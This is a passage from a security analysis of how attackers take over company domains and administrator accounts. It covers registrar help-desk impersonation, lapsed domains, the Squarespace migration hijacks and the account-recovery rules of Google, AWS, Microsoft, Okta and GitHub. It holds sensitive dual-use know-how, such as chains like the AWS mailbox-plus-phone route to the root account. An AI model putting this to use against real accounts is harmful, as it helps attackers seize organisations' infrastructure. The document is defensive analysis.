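Steakhouse Financial, which manages cryptocurrency investments, had protected its registrar account at OVHcloud with hardware-based two-factor sign-in. On 30 March 2026 an attacker phoned OVHcloud, posed as the account's owner and gave enough personal information to pass the identity check. The support agent removed the second factor, according to MEXC's *Steakhouse Financial Confirms DNS Hijack, Says No User Funds Were Lost* (2026). The attacker then signed in and, within seconds, used scripts to delete the remaining second-factor devices and enroll new ones.

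The times that followed, in UTC, show how much the owner could do about it:

- 08:47: Steakhouse sees a notice that someone has changed the email address on its account, and contacts OVH.
- 09:59: A false copy of its website goes live, with a valid certificate.
- 10:34: Steakhouse warns the public.
- 12:56: It regains the OVH account.
- About 13:55: The correct DNS records are back.

The attacker got into the account with one phone call. Steakhouse knew something was wrong 72 minutes before the false site appeared but could not prevent it, and needed more than four hours to get the account back. Wallet software flagged the site quickly, and Steakhouse reported no losses.

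The attacker also asked to transfer the domain to another company, Hostinger. A five-day wait gave Steakhouse time to cancel the transfer and ask Hostinger to reject it. In 2005, the same kind of wait had run out while Panix's registrar took no action. The delay helped Steakhouse because its staff already knew about the theft and were looking for everything the attacker had changed.

Steakhouse admitted that it had not properly assessed the risk that one registrar's support staff could override its hardware protection. AMBCrypto's *Steakhouse postmortem reveals DNS hijack caused by registrar 2FA bypass* quotes Steakhouse calling the registrar a "single point of failure" and adds that the phone call turned leaked credentials into a full takeover. This suggests the attacker already had the password, like the callers in Okta's warning.

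### Cloned voices and the checks that held

AI can now imitate a particular person's voice from a recording, which seems likely to make these calls easier. Imber (2026), in *Your Service Desk Agents Can't Out-Talk an AI*, argues that help desks can no longer rely on agents to notice when a caller sounds wrong. Imber writes for Specops Software, a security vendor with an interest in that conclusion. Kobie (2026), in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, reports Gartner research in which 41% of corporate security chiefs said their organisations had faced AI deepfake attacks in the past year. The figure isn't specific to help desks and doesn't show how many of the attacks worked.

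Documented cases of a cloned voice in a successful reset call are harder to find. Okta, eth.limo and Steakhouse did not mention a cloned voice when they described the attacks. The callers may not have needed one, because a registrar's agent has usually never heard the customer speak, and an outsourced help desk can serve thousands of employees. *Голос из трубки сильнее антивируса* (roughly, "The voice on the phone is stronger than antivirus"; Antipov, 2026) describes research on the Com, a network of criminal groups that was still using support desks to get round multi-factor authentication in November 2026.

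Voice cloning matters more when support staff verify callers by recognising them. An IT manager at a small company may well reset an account for a familiar voice. Okta's visual check is also less reliable than it was in 2023 if the help desk does it by video call, because deepfakes can now imitate people on video.

Nobody seems to have tested registrars and help desks as systematically as the Princeton team tested phone carriers, so the evidence on which checks work comes from a handful of incidents. At OVH, a check based on personal details failed. In another theft, in April 2026, an impostor sent forged identity documents to Traficom, the Finnish registry, and obtained cow.fi, the domain of the cryptocurrency platform CoW Swap. Domain Name Wire's *domain hijack led to crypto heist* (2026) explains that the documents led Traficom to open a dispute with the registrar, Gandi. According to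 CoW Swap's organisation, the attacker got the domain after Gandi did not respond.

CoW Swap had registered the domain through Amazon's Route 53, one of three services that SEAL had described favourably in August 2025. SEAL had also warned that Amazon registers some domain endings through other companies, including Gandi. A customer who chose Amazon for its security could therefore still depend on how Gandi's staff responded to a letter.

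The check with the best record is a call to a number that the customer chose in advance. At escrow.com, the call reached the right person even though the attacker made it. The check would have been stronger if the registrar's software had blocked any change until the call had taken place. However, the number is itself a recovery anchor, and Prince's redirected voicemail shows how someone else might answer it.

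### A registrar account with no recovery

Steakhouse moved to a registrar that supports hardware keys and locks, and began a security review of all its suppliers. OVH had also supported hardware-based sign-in, so the new registrar is safer against the same attack only if its agents can't remove a key after a phone call, or if a lock keeps the domain in place even if they do.

easyDNS proposed a more radical remedy for eth.limo, a move to its sister company Domainsure, which serves customers with especially valuable domains. ForkLog's *Eth.limo Regains Domain Control After easyDNS Breach* (2026) reports that Domainsure has no way to recover an account through support. An impostor who phones there should get nowhere, however good the story.

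DomainSure has argued that most registrars are poorly placed to resist impostors because they make little money on each domain and want to close every support request as cheaply as possible. DomainSure benefits from this argument because it sells an alternative, but the incentive it describes is real. An agent who helps an impostor may even look efficient until the theft is discovered.

*Services* (Ejtel, 2021) lists Domainsure's plans for .com and a few other domain endings at $69, $99 and $999 a year; customers with other endings have to ask for a price. The same page, last updated in May 2025, advertises "Industry Leading Account Recovery", which is hard to reconcile with the later statements that Domainsure offers none. Domainsure may have changed its policy, or it may still have some exceptional procedure. A customer would need to know which before relying on the service.

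The larger drawback of removing support resets is the risk of losing the account for good. Suppose the registrar login requires a password and a hardware key, and support can also restore access. Büttner and Gruschka's method gives this setup a lockout score of 2. If support can no longer restore access, the score falls to 1. A spare key doesn't raise it, because both keys require the same password, and an owner who loses it can no longer reset it.

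A second administrator with a separate password and key brings the score back to 2, and an outsider still needs two things to get in. The company then does the job the support desk used to do, and must make sure the second administrator still works there.

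## Domains that lapse, move or sit with a reseller, 2022 to 2026

If a domain's owner stops paying for it, the registration lapses and anyone may take the name, even if the registrar refuses to reset accounts over the phone. The new owner receives whatever mail people still send to the previous owner at that domain, without having to break in or deceive anybody. The thief of commercials.com used a lapsed domain this way in 2005.

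PyPI, the public index from which programmers download Python software, describes the usual timetable for expired domains in *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025). The owner generally has up to 45 days after expiry to renew at the normal price. A 30-day *redemption period* follows, when recovering the domain costs roughly $70 to $200 or more. The registry releases the domain five days after that period ends.

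The new owner can then set up a *catch-all* mailbox, which accepts mail for every address at the domain, even those the new owner doesn't know. The Swiss government's cybersecurity centre (NCSC) warns in *When old domain names fall into the wrong hands* (2026) that this is enough to reset passwords at any online service that still has an old address on file.

Infoblox (2026), a DNS security company, counted about 50,400 re-registrations of lapsed domains a day under generic endings such as .com in the first half of 2026, nearly a fifth of all registrations under those endings. With country-code endings, the figure was about 65,000 a day, which is probably too low because many country registries don't publish the dates Infoblox needs.

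Most people who buy lapsed domains are probably harmless. SIDN, the Dutch registry, notes in *Used domain names are valuable* that their motives are usually honest. Criminals also buy these domains, and *Hackers Spend Nearly $7 Million on Expired Domains* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes large purchases, but those buyers mainly wanted the domains' existing web traffic and good reputation. Nobody seems to have counted how many people buy a domain to receive password-reset emails.

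Owners often let a domain lapse by accident, because a renewal notice went to a forgotten mailbox or the employee who handled renewals left. Infoblox lost one of its domains after missing a few emails. The new owner wanted $40,000 for it, and Infoblox declined. In Belgium, the ethical hacker Inti De Ceukelaire paid €8 each for 107 lapsed domains that had belonged to police zones, hospitals and other public services, according to Outpost24's *How to track down your expired domain names before hackers do*. The domains gave him access to 848 work email addresses.

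### The ctx package

In May 2022 somebody used a lapsed domain to take over ctx, a small Python package whose owner had not updated it since 2014. The owner's PyPI account had no second factor, and its email address was on a domain that had expired. Python Security's *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project* (2022) gives the times in UTC:

- 10 May: Somebody requests a password reset for the account. Nobody has re-registered the domain yet.
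- 14 May, 18:40: Somebody registers the domain.
- 18:52: The same person, presumably, resets the account's password.
- 19:18: The first malicious version of ctx appears.
- 24 May, 10:07: PyPI removes the package after several people report it.

The takeover was complete 38 minutes after the attacker bought the domain. The malicious versions collected *environment variables*, the settings in which programmers often keep passwords and cloud access keys, and sent them to a remote server. PyPI's administrators estimated 27,000 malicious downloads, but most of the rise above normal came from servers that automatically copy the index, so fewer people were affected than that figure suggests. The administrators still told anyone who had installed the package to replace their keys, including those for Amazon's cloud. A company could therefore have its cloud keys stolen because a volunteer had not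 renewed a domain.

### How many accounts were exposed

ctx was not unusual in depending on a lapsed domain. Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, examined npm, the equivalent index for JavaScript. They took a snapshot of 1.63 million packages in June 2021, extracted about 93,000 domains from the maintainers' email addresses, and asked GoDaddy which were for sale. GoDaddy's bulk search returned 5,346, but when the researchers looked up 50 of them individually, 33 were not for sale after all. They then checked the whole list by hand.

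That left 2,818 maintainer addresses on domains that anyone could buy. The maintainers owned 8,494 packages, about half a percent of the total, which averaged 53,000 downloads each in the previous year. A buyer could not have taken over every one of these accounts. Some maintainers may have had a second factor, or a different address on the account from the one in the package. But the bulk search may also have missed domains that were for sale, and the researchers thought the true number could be higher.

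After the ctx theft, PyPI's administrators considered checking for expired domains but worried about the extra work. They ran the first bulk check in April 2025. When a domain enters the redemption period, PyPI now marks addresses on it as unverified and stops sending password resets to them. The redemption period starts about 35 days before a stranger can register the domain, so PyPI normally has time to act. Between early June and mid-August 2025, it marked more than 1,800 addresses as unverified for this reason.

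The check misses some changes of ownership. It does not look for ordinary transfers between two parties, which PyPI assumes are legitimate. Infoblox notes that registrars auction some expiring domains before the registry deletes them, and a domain sold that way might never enter the redemption period. PyPI also warns about its manual account recovery, which may ask for proof through other services the user controls. An impostor can supply that proof if those services use the same lapsed address.

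Still, the check protects the most vulnerable accounts. Any PyPI account active since the start of 2024 has a second factor, but dormant accounts, like the ctx owner's, may have only a password and an old email address.

Other services verify a domain only once. Maven Central, an index of Java software, lets whoever controls example.com publish under the name com.example after adding a TXT record to the domain. Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, found that about 15% of these publishing rights had outlasted the ownership of the domain behind them. In 214 cases, someone published software after the domain was re-registered. The study does not show that any of this software was malicious. The former owner keeps the right to publish, and the new owner can also gain it by passing the check, so two unrelated parties can publish under one trusted name.

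Certificates expire, which limits this problem. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that only about 3% of certificates for newly created domains outlasted the ownership of the domain. The Ethereum Name Service can link a domain to a cryptocurrency wallet. Its older method checked each link once and then recorded it on the blockchain, and about 24% of those links had outlasted the ownership. Its newer method checks the DNS at every use, so it leaves no outdated links.

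### Failed startups and "Sign in with Google"

When a startup fails, there may be nobody left to renew its domain or close its accounts. Dylan Ayrey of the security company Truffle Security bought one such domain and re-created the former employees' email addresses in Google's office suite. He reported in *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw* (January 2025) that he could then use "Sign in with Google" to enter the employees' old accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion and Zoom, and at personnel systems that held social security numbers.

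When someone clicks "Sign in with Google", Google sends the service the person's email address and company domain. Many services match those to an existing account and can't distinguish a re-created employee's Google account from the original, so Ayrey didn't need a password reset. A hardware key on the original Google account would not have helped, because he never signed in to it. He could not read the startup's old mail, but the chat messages and personnel files were in the other services.

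Google also sends a permanent identifier for each user, called *sub*, which would be different for a re-created account. A Google spokesperson told Candid.Technology that services should use it and that customers should close out their domains properly. Computing's *Vulnerability in Google's OAuth System exposes millions to risk* described this as putting the responsibility on businesses. Ayrey did not think *sub* was a workable answer, because an engineer at a large technology company had told him that it changed in about 0.04% of sign-ins, or hundreds of users a week at that company.

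The figure comes from one unnamed engineer, but the difficulty is plausible. A service that relied strictly on *sub* would lock those users out and need a way to let them back in. If it emailed them a link, the domain's new owner would get the link too. Google's advice about closing domains is sound, but the companies most at risk have no staff to follow it.

Ayrey had reported the problem on 30 September 2024, and Google marked it "won't fix" two days later. On 9 December a security conference accepted his talk on the subject, and on 19 December Google reopened the report. It later paid him $1,337 and said it was working on a fix. Ayrey had proposed two new identifiers, one for the user and one for the company's workspace, that would stay the same when the domain changed owners. No fix existed when he published, and it is unclear whether Google has since made one.

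He found more than 100,000 failed startups' domains for sale and estimated that over 10 million accounts were at risk. The estimate is rough because he assumed ten employees per startup and ten services per employee, and tested only one domain. A company still in business faces a smaller version of the problem when it drops an old domain after changing its name or absorbing another firm.

### Expired domains that belong to somebody else

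A company that renews all its own domains can still depend on one that has lapsed. Its MX records may list several mail servers in order of preference, and senders try the preferred one first. *The Perils of Expired Domains*, by the security company watchTowr, describes clients that had moved to a modern mail provider but left an old server, whose domain had expired, at the top of the list. Senders could not reach the old server and fell back to the new provider, so mail kept arriving and nobody noticed.

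Anyone who registered the old server's domain, for about $8, would have controlled the preferred destination for the company's mail, including password reset links. watchTowr monitors more than 200,000 host names and calls the cluster of affected ones significant, but doesn't give a count. One MX record is simple to check, but a large organisation has thousands, and the domains they refer to can lapse at any time.

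In 2024 watchTowr found that the .mobi registry had let the domain of its old WHOIS server expire in December 2023. WHOIS is a lookup service for domain registrations, and each domain ending has its own server. The registry had moved its server to a new address some years earlier. watchTowr bought the expired domain and started its own WHOIS server there on 30 August (*We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE*, 2024). By 4 September more than 135,000 systems had sent it 2.5 million queries. Some came from the registrar Name.com, which belongs to the same company as the .mobi registry, according to Domain Incite.

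Some issuers of domain-validated certificates also looked up the domain owner's email address in WHOIS and sent an approval link there. When watchTowr began ordering a certificate for microsoft.mobi from GlobalSign, the issuer looked up the contact on watchTowr's server and offered watchTowr's own email address as a valid place to send the link. watchTowr stopped there and never obtained a certificate, so it did not prove the last step, but nothing obvious would have prevented it.

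GlobalSign switched to the correct server on 10 September, according to the incident record on Mozilla's bug tracker (Mozilla, 2024). This fixed one entry in GlobalSign's list but did not change the method. Another contributor to the record wanted a wider discussion because other issuers were affected, and Tyrel (2024) raised the method on Mozilla's mailing list the next day, in *Sources of Domain Contact Information?* The weakness resembles that of an emailed password reset, because an issuer that takes the domain owner's address from WHOIS is trusting whoever runs the WHOIS server.

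### The move from Google Domains to Squarespace

Control can also shift when a registrar sells its business. In 2023 the website builder Squarespace agreed to buy Google Domains, a registrar with roughly 10 million domains, and spent the following year moving customers across. Between 9 and 12 July 2024, attackers hijacked the domains of at least a dozen organisations, mostly in cryptocurrency, that had been part of the move. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) named Celer Network, Compound Finance, Pendle Finance and Unstoppable Domains. The attackers sent some visitors to phishing sites and changed MX records to collect email.

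Three researchers who work with SEAL and helped the victims published *Squarespace Security Advisory* soon after the attacks (samczsun, tayvano and AndrewMohawk, 2024). According to the advisory, Squarespace had linked each domain in advance to the email addresses that had managed it at Google, whether or not those people had opened a Squarespace account. Squarespace also let people open an account without proving that they owned the email address. An attacker could therefore open an account with the email address of a domain manager who had not yet done so, and gain control of the domain.

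People who had left the company were especially likely to have such accounts. Taylor Monahan of the wallet maker MetaMask gave KrebsOnSecurity the example of a billing administrator who had left five years earlier and would never respond to Squarespace's invitation. Minor contributors had also received access, and many teams did not know that these accounts existed. Monahan also said that Squarespace offered no audit logs and did not email a domain's owner when a "domain manager" made changes.

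Squarespace published its own account on 18 July, in Squarespace's *Domain Hijacking* (2024), and it contradicts the researchers on almost every point.

| Question | samczsun and colleagues | Squarespace |
|---|---|---|
| How did the attackers get in? | They claimed accounts that nobody had set up, through an email sign-up that Squarespace did not verify | They exploited a weakness in sign-in through outside providers; there is no evidence that unverified email logins played a part |
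| Did the move weaken multi-factor authentication? | Yes, accounts that nobody had logged in to had none, and it may have been switched off for others | No, the move did not change it |
| Did the attackers get into Google Workspace? | Yes, through Squarespace's access as a reseller | There is no evidence of it, and no customer reported it |

The two sides may be describing different sign-in methods when they disagree about multi-factor authentication. Google Domains customers had signed in with a Google account and whatever second factor protected it. Squarespace could have kept that sign-in and added another, by email and password, that had no second factor.

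The disagreement about how the attackers got in is harder to resolve. Squarespace has the sign-in records, and it said the attacks stopped after it fixed the weakness at 12:19 p.m. New York time on 12 July. But it never described the weakness, so outsiders cannot check its explanation. KrebsOnSecurity reported that by the weekend after the attacks, Squarespace had removed the option to log in by email, which fits the researchers' explanation but could also have been a precaution. A note on the longer retrospective by samczsun, tayvano and AndrewMohawk (2024) states that Squarespace's conclusions "run contrary to what we observed". In both versions the owners, most of whom had stayed with a registrar that changed hands, had done nothing wrong.

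### A reseller's access to Google Workspace

The claim about Google Workspace matters most for administrator accounts. Google Domains had sold Workspace subscriptions along with domains, and Squarespace took over as the reseller of those subscriptions. The researchers' advisory warns that an administrator of the Squarespace account could add a new Workspace administrator without being one already. In the notation of the toy example:

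Workspace administrator = Workspace sign-in OR Squarespace account

If that is right, an attacker with the Squarespace account did not need to reroute mail or wait for a reset link. A hardware key on the existing administrators' accounts would not have helped either, because the attacker was creating a new account. The researchers reported that attackers used this access to add accounts and devices, turn off strong authentication and read existing email. Control of the domain alone would not have given them the old messages.

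Squarespace replied that it only manages billing as a reseller and that customers reach Workspace directly with their Google accounts. This explains how customers sign in but doesn't address whether a reseller can create an administrator. The researchers' advisory names the Squarespace service account that victims should look for in Google's administrator logs, and the models of the phone and computer that the attacker enrolled. These details are hard to explain unless somebody had looked at a real victim's logs. The researchers did not name a victim whose Workspace had been taken over, but their evidence on this question is stronger than Squarespace's denial.

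Customers can switch off a reseller's access in Workspace, and the researchers recommended doing so. But a company must first know that it has a reseller. Many of these customers had bought everything from Google and may not have realised that another firm was now their reseller.

### Domains bought through Vercel

On 30 and 31 October 2026, attackers redirected visitors from at least 12 cryptocurrency websites to pages that tried to empty their wallets. CircleID's *DNS Hijacking Campaign Targets 12 Cryptocurrency Sites as Registrar-Level Compromise Investigated* reports that Blockaid first noticed the attacks on two projects, Flap and Kintsu, and then found the same malicious code on ten more sites. Kintsu had bought its domain through Vercel, which hosts websites and also sells domains. Kintsu said the attackers had taken the domain "at the registrar level" and that it could not have prevented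 this.

Vercel's registration partner is Name.com. Basis Desk's *Name.com Probes Domain Hijacks Targeting 10 DeFi Front Ends* (2026), an AI-written summary of Vercel's notice, reports that Vercel had identified ten affected domains connected to its platform and that Name.com had restored them all. Vercel did not name the owners, so it is unclear how its ten domains match Blockaid's 12 sites. The cause was still unknown on 2 November. Name.com had promised updates, but no published explanation has turned up since.

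The attackers could have entered through Vercel, Name.com or the connection between them, and what the owners should have done differently depends on which. A hardware key on a Vercel account would not have stopped someone already inside Name.com. The reports do not mention stolen mail, though changing the nameservers would also have let the attackers steal it.

Kintsu knew to contact both companies, but a customer who buys a domain from a hosting platform gets one bill and one login, and may not learn which registrar's staff can also change the domain until something goes wrong.

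## Recovery rules for root and super-administrator accounts, 2024 to 2026

How much a thief can do with a company's domain depends on what Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other providers accept as proof when an administrator can't sign in. The published rules differ widely. At Google, control of the domain can be enough to reset a super-administrator's password within minutes, while GitHub also requires something the owner has used before, such as a known device. Providers revise these rules often and may run checks they don't publish, so an account can be harder to take over than the documentation suggests.

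### Google Workspace

Google gives a super-administrator who has forgotten the password two automated ways to regain access. If the account has a recovery email address or phone number, Google sends it a code that lets the administrator reset the password. The other way is to prove control of the company's domain by adding a CNAME record to its DNS. If Google finds the record, the administrator can set a new password. Google describes the DNS method as the option for accounts without recovery details, but it is unclear whether adding a recovery phone number disables it.

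If Google doesn't find the DNS record at once, the administrator gives a contact address other than the locked account and answers some questions about the account. Not every answer has to be right. Google emails a reset link to the contact address once it finds the record, and stops looking for the record after 48 hours. A thief who can log in to the DNS host therefore doesn't need to reroute any mail, because the link goes to an address the thief chose.

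A separate Google help page describes a process with more human involvement. A support agent contacts the administrator after the record is added, and customers who bought their domain when they signed up for Workspace must fill out a form and wait for an agent. Google may treat the two groups differently, or one of the pages may be out of date.

When the automated process fails, Google may offer *support-assisted recovery*. The customer must show that they own the domain and its data. They publish another DNS record, which Google says can take up to 24 hours to spread, and request a reset. Support staff then take over and may ask for more evidence, though Google doesn't publish what that evidence is.

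An ordinary employee can also become a super-administrator. The employee signs in to an active Workspace account, proves control of the domain with a DNS record, and asks Google for a promotion. Google contacts the existing administrators and promotes the employee if they are inactive and don't respond. In the notation of the toy example:

New super-administrator = domain control AND ordinary account AND no answer from the administrators

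An outsider can usually get a junior employee's login much more easily than an administrator's, so the last condition is the main protection. It should work at a company whose administrators use the system every day. It is weaker at a company that follows common security advice and keeps its super-administrator accounts for emergencies, since those accounts may look inactive. Google doesn't state how long it waits or which addresses it writes to. If it wrote only to addresses on the stolen domain, the thief might receive the question.

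### The setting that turns self-recovery off

In January 2020 Google (2020) introduced a setting that controls whether super-administrators can recover their own accounts. The setting was off for all new customers and most existing ones. Google still described it that way in 2024, with an exception for existing customers that had fewer than three super-administrators or fewer than 500 users.

The default has since changed. Google's *Allow super administrators to recover their password* lists seven editions for which self-recovery is off by default, among them Business Plus and Cloud Identity Premium. It is on by default for every other edition, including Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus, which Google sells to large companies. A security team that checked the default a few years ago and left the setting alone may now be wrong about whether self-recovery is on.

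Google recommends turning self-recovery off if a company has several super-administrators who can help each other. Someone who then clicks "Forgot password?" sees only a message to contact an administrator. Turning it off blocks the codes sent to a recovery mailbox or phone. It presumably also blocks the automated CNAME reset, since that is part of the same process, but Google doesn't say so explicitly.

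Google Support and the promotion of an ordinary user both remain available with the setting off, and both begin with proof of domain control. Turning it off still helps, because a domain thief must then convince a Google employee to get into the account, but the company depends on how well that employee can tell an impostor from a customer.

A related setting lets companies stop their users from adding recovery details, but Google's *Allow users to add password recovery details* notes that super-administrators can use phone recovery even then. An administrator who believes that nobody in the company can recover an account by phone may therefore be wrong about super-administrator accounts.

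Since June 2026, Google Workspace has sent an alert when any administrator's password changes, according to Google's *Enhanced security monitoring with expanded Admin password reset alerts* (2026). Previously, it did so only for super-administrators. The alert is on by default. TechRadar's *Simple Google Workspace update could save you from cybersecurity disaster* reported that Workspace also emails administrators when someone changes the primary administrator or the company's single sign-on settings. These alerts are most useful when a colleague sees them, because if a company has only one administrator, they may go only to the stolen account.

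### Amazon Web Services

The root user of an account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, signs in with an email address and a password. Anyone who can read that mailbox can reset the password. AWS's *Reset a lost or forgotten root user password* describes the process: a person enters the address and passes a CAPTCHA, and AWS emails a reset link to that address. Resetting the password does not remove the second factor, which AWS now requires every root user to set up within 35 days of first trying to sign in.

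The owner can get past a lost second factor with the mailbox and a phone. According to AWS's *Recover an MFA protected identity in IAM*, the owner enters the password, follows a link sent to the root mailbox, and answers an automated call to the phone number registered for the account. The AWS website shows a six-digit code, which the owner types on the phone's keypad. AWS then lets them in, and they can deactivate the lost device. This works even if the device was a hardware security key. Combined with the password reset, the rule is:

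Root user = (password OR root mailbox) AND (second factor OR (root mailbox AND registered phone))

Expanded, it gives three minimal sets:

- password and second factor
- root mailbox and second factor
- root mailbox and registered phone

An attacker who controls the root account's email address and phone number can recover the account without its password or security key. The attacker can get both by stealing the domain that the email address is on and SIM-swapping the phone number.

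Redirecting voicemail, which was enough to compromise Matthew Prince's account in 2012, wouldn't work here because someone has to type the code shown on the screen into the phone. An attacker who has taken over the phone number could still do this.

They may not even need to take it over, because a lesser administrator can change the number. AWS itself suggests this to owners whose registered phone is out of date. AWS (2025) names the one permission that the change requires, and AWS's *PutContactInformation* shows how software can make it with a single request. Neither describes a confirmation from the old number. That gives another line:

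Registered phone = phone line OR permission to edit contact details

In the first section, a second factor on the root account was enough to stop an administrator who rerouted the root user's mail through the DNS. It isn't enough if that administrator can also edit the account's contact details, as administrators with full access normally can. The company may have granted that access on the assumption that only the root user could do certain things, such as change the root email address of a standalone account.

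A customer can ask AWS Support to disable the email-and-phone fallback. Every remaining way into the root account then requires the second factor, apart from whatever AWS Support itself will accept. This is probably the most valuable little-known setting in this area, and AWS mentions it in one sentence of its page on root users.

AWS advises customers who keep the fallback to have separate groups manage the mailbox and the phone, with no one person having access to both. It also recommends a group mailbox that the company uses for nothing else. However, a super-administrator of the company's email system can add themselves to the group mailbox, and then needs only the phone.

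AWS records each request for a root password reset in the customer's activity log, and tells customers to check that log if they receive a reset link they didn't ask for. It can also raise an alarm when someone signs in as the root user, but the customer has to set up the alarm and choose who receives it.

### Member accounts without a root password

Large customers divide their work among many AWS accounts. One of them, the *management account*, controls the rest, which AWS calls *member accounts*. Each member account used to come with its own root user, whose mailbox, password and phone number the customer had to protect.

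In November 2024 AWS (2024) began letting customers delete the root credentials of member accounts from one place. Once a customer removes an account's root password, access keys and second factor, nobody can sign in as its root user or recover the password. AWS's *Centralize root access for member accounts* explains that new accounts a customer creates within its organisation have no root credentials by default. In Classmethod's *I tried recovering AWS account root user credentials*, an engineer asked for a reset on such an account and got an error message with an instruction to contact his administrator.

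This effectively blocks account recovery as a route into member accounts. A thief who bought the lapsed domain of a firm the company had absorbed could receive mail for a forgotten root address there, but would have no password to reset. Older accounts, however, keep their root credentials until someone enables the feature and deletes them.

The management account, or another account it has delegated this to, can reverse the deletion by allowing password recovery for the member again, because AWS reserves a few tasks for a signed-in root user. Anyone who can read the member's root mailbox can then set a new password. The management account can also choose that mailbox by changing the member's root email address. AWS sends the confirmation code to the new address, according to AWS's *Update the root user email address*.

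The management account keeps its own root user, along with the mailbox, the phone and the recovery fallback that combines them. A company with 200 accounts may go from 200 sets of recovery anchors to one, but whoever controls that set can reach all the other accounts. The change is still worthwhile, because a company can hardly monitor 200 mailboxes but can put one address on a well-protected domain, register spare keys and ask AWS to switch off the fallback.

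### Microsoft Entra

Entra ID is Microsoft's identity provider. Each customer's directory is a *tenant*, and its super-administrators are called Global Administrators. Microsoft's procedure for taking over a tenant with a DNS record applies only to *unmanaged* tenants, which Microsoft defines as those with no Global Administrator. They arise when an employee signs up for a Microsoft service with a work email address without involving the IT department.

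Somebody who can add a TXT record to the domain can take such a tenant over in two ways, which Microsoft sets out:

- **Internal takeover:** They sign up with an address on the domain, add the record and become the tenant's Global Administrator.
- **External takeover:** They attach the domain to a tenant they already run. Its users, subscriptions and licences move across with it. Microsoft doesn't normally support this for tenants that use SharePoint or OneDrive, but there is an option to force it, and Microsoft deletes the old tenant ten days later.

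The instructions include no waiting period and no notice to the employees who use the tenant. A domain thief could therefore gain control of whatever those employees had set up, though not of the company's main directory. A company can remove the risk by finding its unmanaged tenants and taking them over itself.

Proving control of a domain doesn't give someone access to a Microsoft tenant that already has a Global Administrator. Ther (2026) wrote in *Single Global Admin Lockout* that he had lost access to his tenant's only Global Administrator account. He could edit the domain's DNS and offered to prove ownership, but he still had to ask Microsoft to escalate the case to its Data Protection team. That team also handles domains stuck in tenants that nobody can access. Mogotu (2026) reported in *Domain Takeover* that he had verified his domain by TXT record and asked for its release, and Microsoft's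 staff passed the request to the same team. Microsoft doesn't publish what the team accepts as proof.

Microsoft advises customers to avoid the need for account recovery by creating at least two emergency administrator accounts. These accounts should have addresses under onmicrosoft.com, a domain that Microsoft runs, and no link to an outside identity provider. A thief who takes over the company's domain then gets no mail for those accounts, and the company can still sign in to them if its usual identity provider fails.

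A newer kind of recovery relies on identity documents. *How Microsoft Entra Face Check Fixes Recovery Gap in Phishing-Resistant Authentication* reported it as generally available in 2026. An outside firm checks the employee's passport or driving licence. Microsoft's software compares a live image of the employee's face with the photo on the document, then compares the name with the one in the company's directory. If everything matches, the employee gets a temporary pass and registers new ways of signing in. When Microsoft previewed the service, it named three checking firms and put their coverage at 192 countries.

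This recovery needs no mailbox, phone number or domain, so nearly every theft described so far would fail against it. Its weak point is the identity document, because the software compares the face with the photo on the card rather than with one the employer already holds. In the SEC case, Eric Council got a replacement SIM with a card that showed his own face and the victim's name. A card like that would pass both the face and name comparisons if the checking firm missed the forgery. Specialist firms are presumably better at spotting forgeries than a shop assistant, but Microsoft gives no error rates.

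The name comparison is a weaker check than it might appear, because a customer can choose a relaxed match. In Microsoft's example, a passport for "Maria Elena Garcia Lopez" matches a directory entry for Maria Garcia. A customer can also add its own check against personnel or badge records, which a forger would find harder to pass. Microsoft suggests that some accounts, such as a chief executive's, may be too sensitive for self-service and should go through a process that involves a person. It doesn't mention Global Administrators there, but the argument applies to them at least as strongly.

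### Okta and GitHub

Okta publishes the least about how it verifies locked-out administrators. In *How Does Okta Verify Ownership for Locked Out Admin Accounts?*, zg8mw (2025) asked on the company's support forum and learned only that engineers conduct "rigorous verifications". Paying customers could ask their account manager for more detail. Secrecy makes it harder for an impostor to prepare, but it also prevents customers from judging whether the check is adequate. In 2023, Okta itself warned that other companies' help desks were readily resetting super-administrator accounts.

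An Okta representative told User17701983935681775947, who had lost the enrolled device and had no other super-administrator, that Okta Support could reset the second factor for an organisation with a paid service. JafferM.93703 (2025), in *Okta Admin is Locked Out and Cannot Login*, lost all administrator access during a change of IT supplier and was told that a support ticket was the only way to regain it. Free and developer accounts don't have this option. Okta told 8cztx, whose phone had died, that only the primary administrator could reset such an account.

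The owners of a company's GitHub organisation are individual users, so the organisation is only as safe as their accounts. If an owner with two-factor sign-in forgets the password, GitHub emails a reset link but requires the second factor before the owner can choose a new password. An owner who has also lost the second factor must verify an email address and present an SSH key (a credential programmers use to connect to servers), an access token or a device that has signed in before. GitHub's staff review the request within three business days. If they approve it, the owner gets a link that disables two-factor sign-in, as GitHub's *New 2FA account recovery options via password reset flow* (2023) explains.

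Someone with none of those things permanently loses access to the account, according to GitHub's *Recovering your account if you lose your 2FA credentials*. The rule is meant to keep out domain thieves, who also have none of them.

GitHub's recovery rules have gaps. A stolen laptop may be a known device and also hold an SSH key, so a thief with the laptop and access to the mailbox can apply for recovery. Programmers often keep access tokens in environment variables, the settings that the malicious ctx package collected. And unless the user picks a particular backup address, GitHub accepts password reset requests through any verified address on the account, including an old work address whose domain has lapsed.

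### Hardware keys and outside identity providers

| Provider and anchor | What it resets | Does the second factor survive? | Who is notified | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: recovery email or phone | Password | Probably | Administrators, by alert | None stated |
| Google: CNAME record | Password | Probably | Administrators, by alert | Minutes, or up to 48 hours |
| Google: domain proof through support | Password | Not published | Administrators, by alert | Up to 24 hours for the record, then a review |
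| Google: domain proof and an ordinary account | Creates a super-administrator | Yes, but the new administrator doesn't need it | Existing administrators, beforehand | Not published |
| AWS: root mailbox | Password | Yes | Root mailbox and activity log | None stated |
| AWS: root mailbox and phone | Password and second factor | No | Root mailbox, phone and activity log | None stated |
| Microsoft: domain proof for an unmanaged tenant | Creates a Global Administrator | There was no administrator to protect | Nobody, according to the instructions | Until the record is visible |
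| Microsoft: identity document and face | Sign-in methods | No | Not published | None stated |
| Okta: support | Second factor | No | Not published | Not published |
| GitHub: email | Nothing by itself, if the account has a second factor | Yes | The mailbox that gets the link | None stated |
| GitHub: email and a key, token or known device | Password and second factor | No | Primary and backup addresses | Up to three business days |

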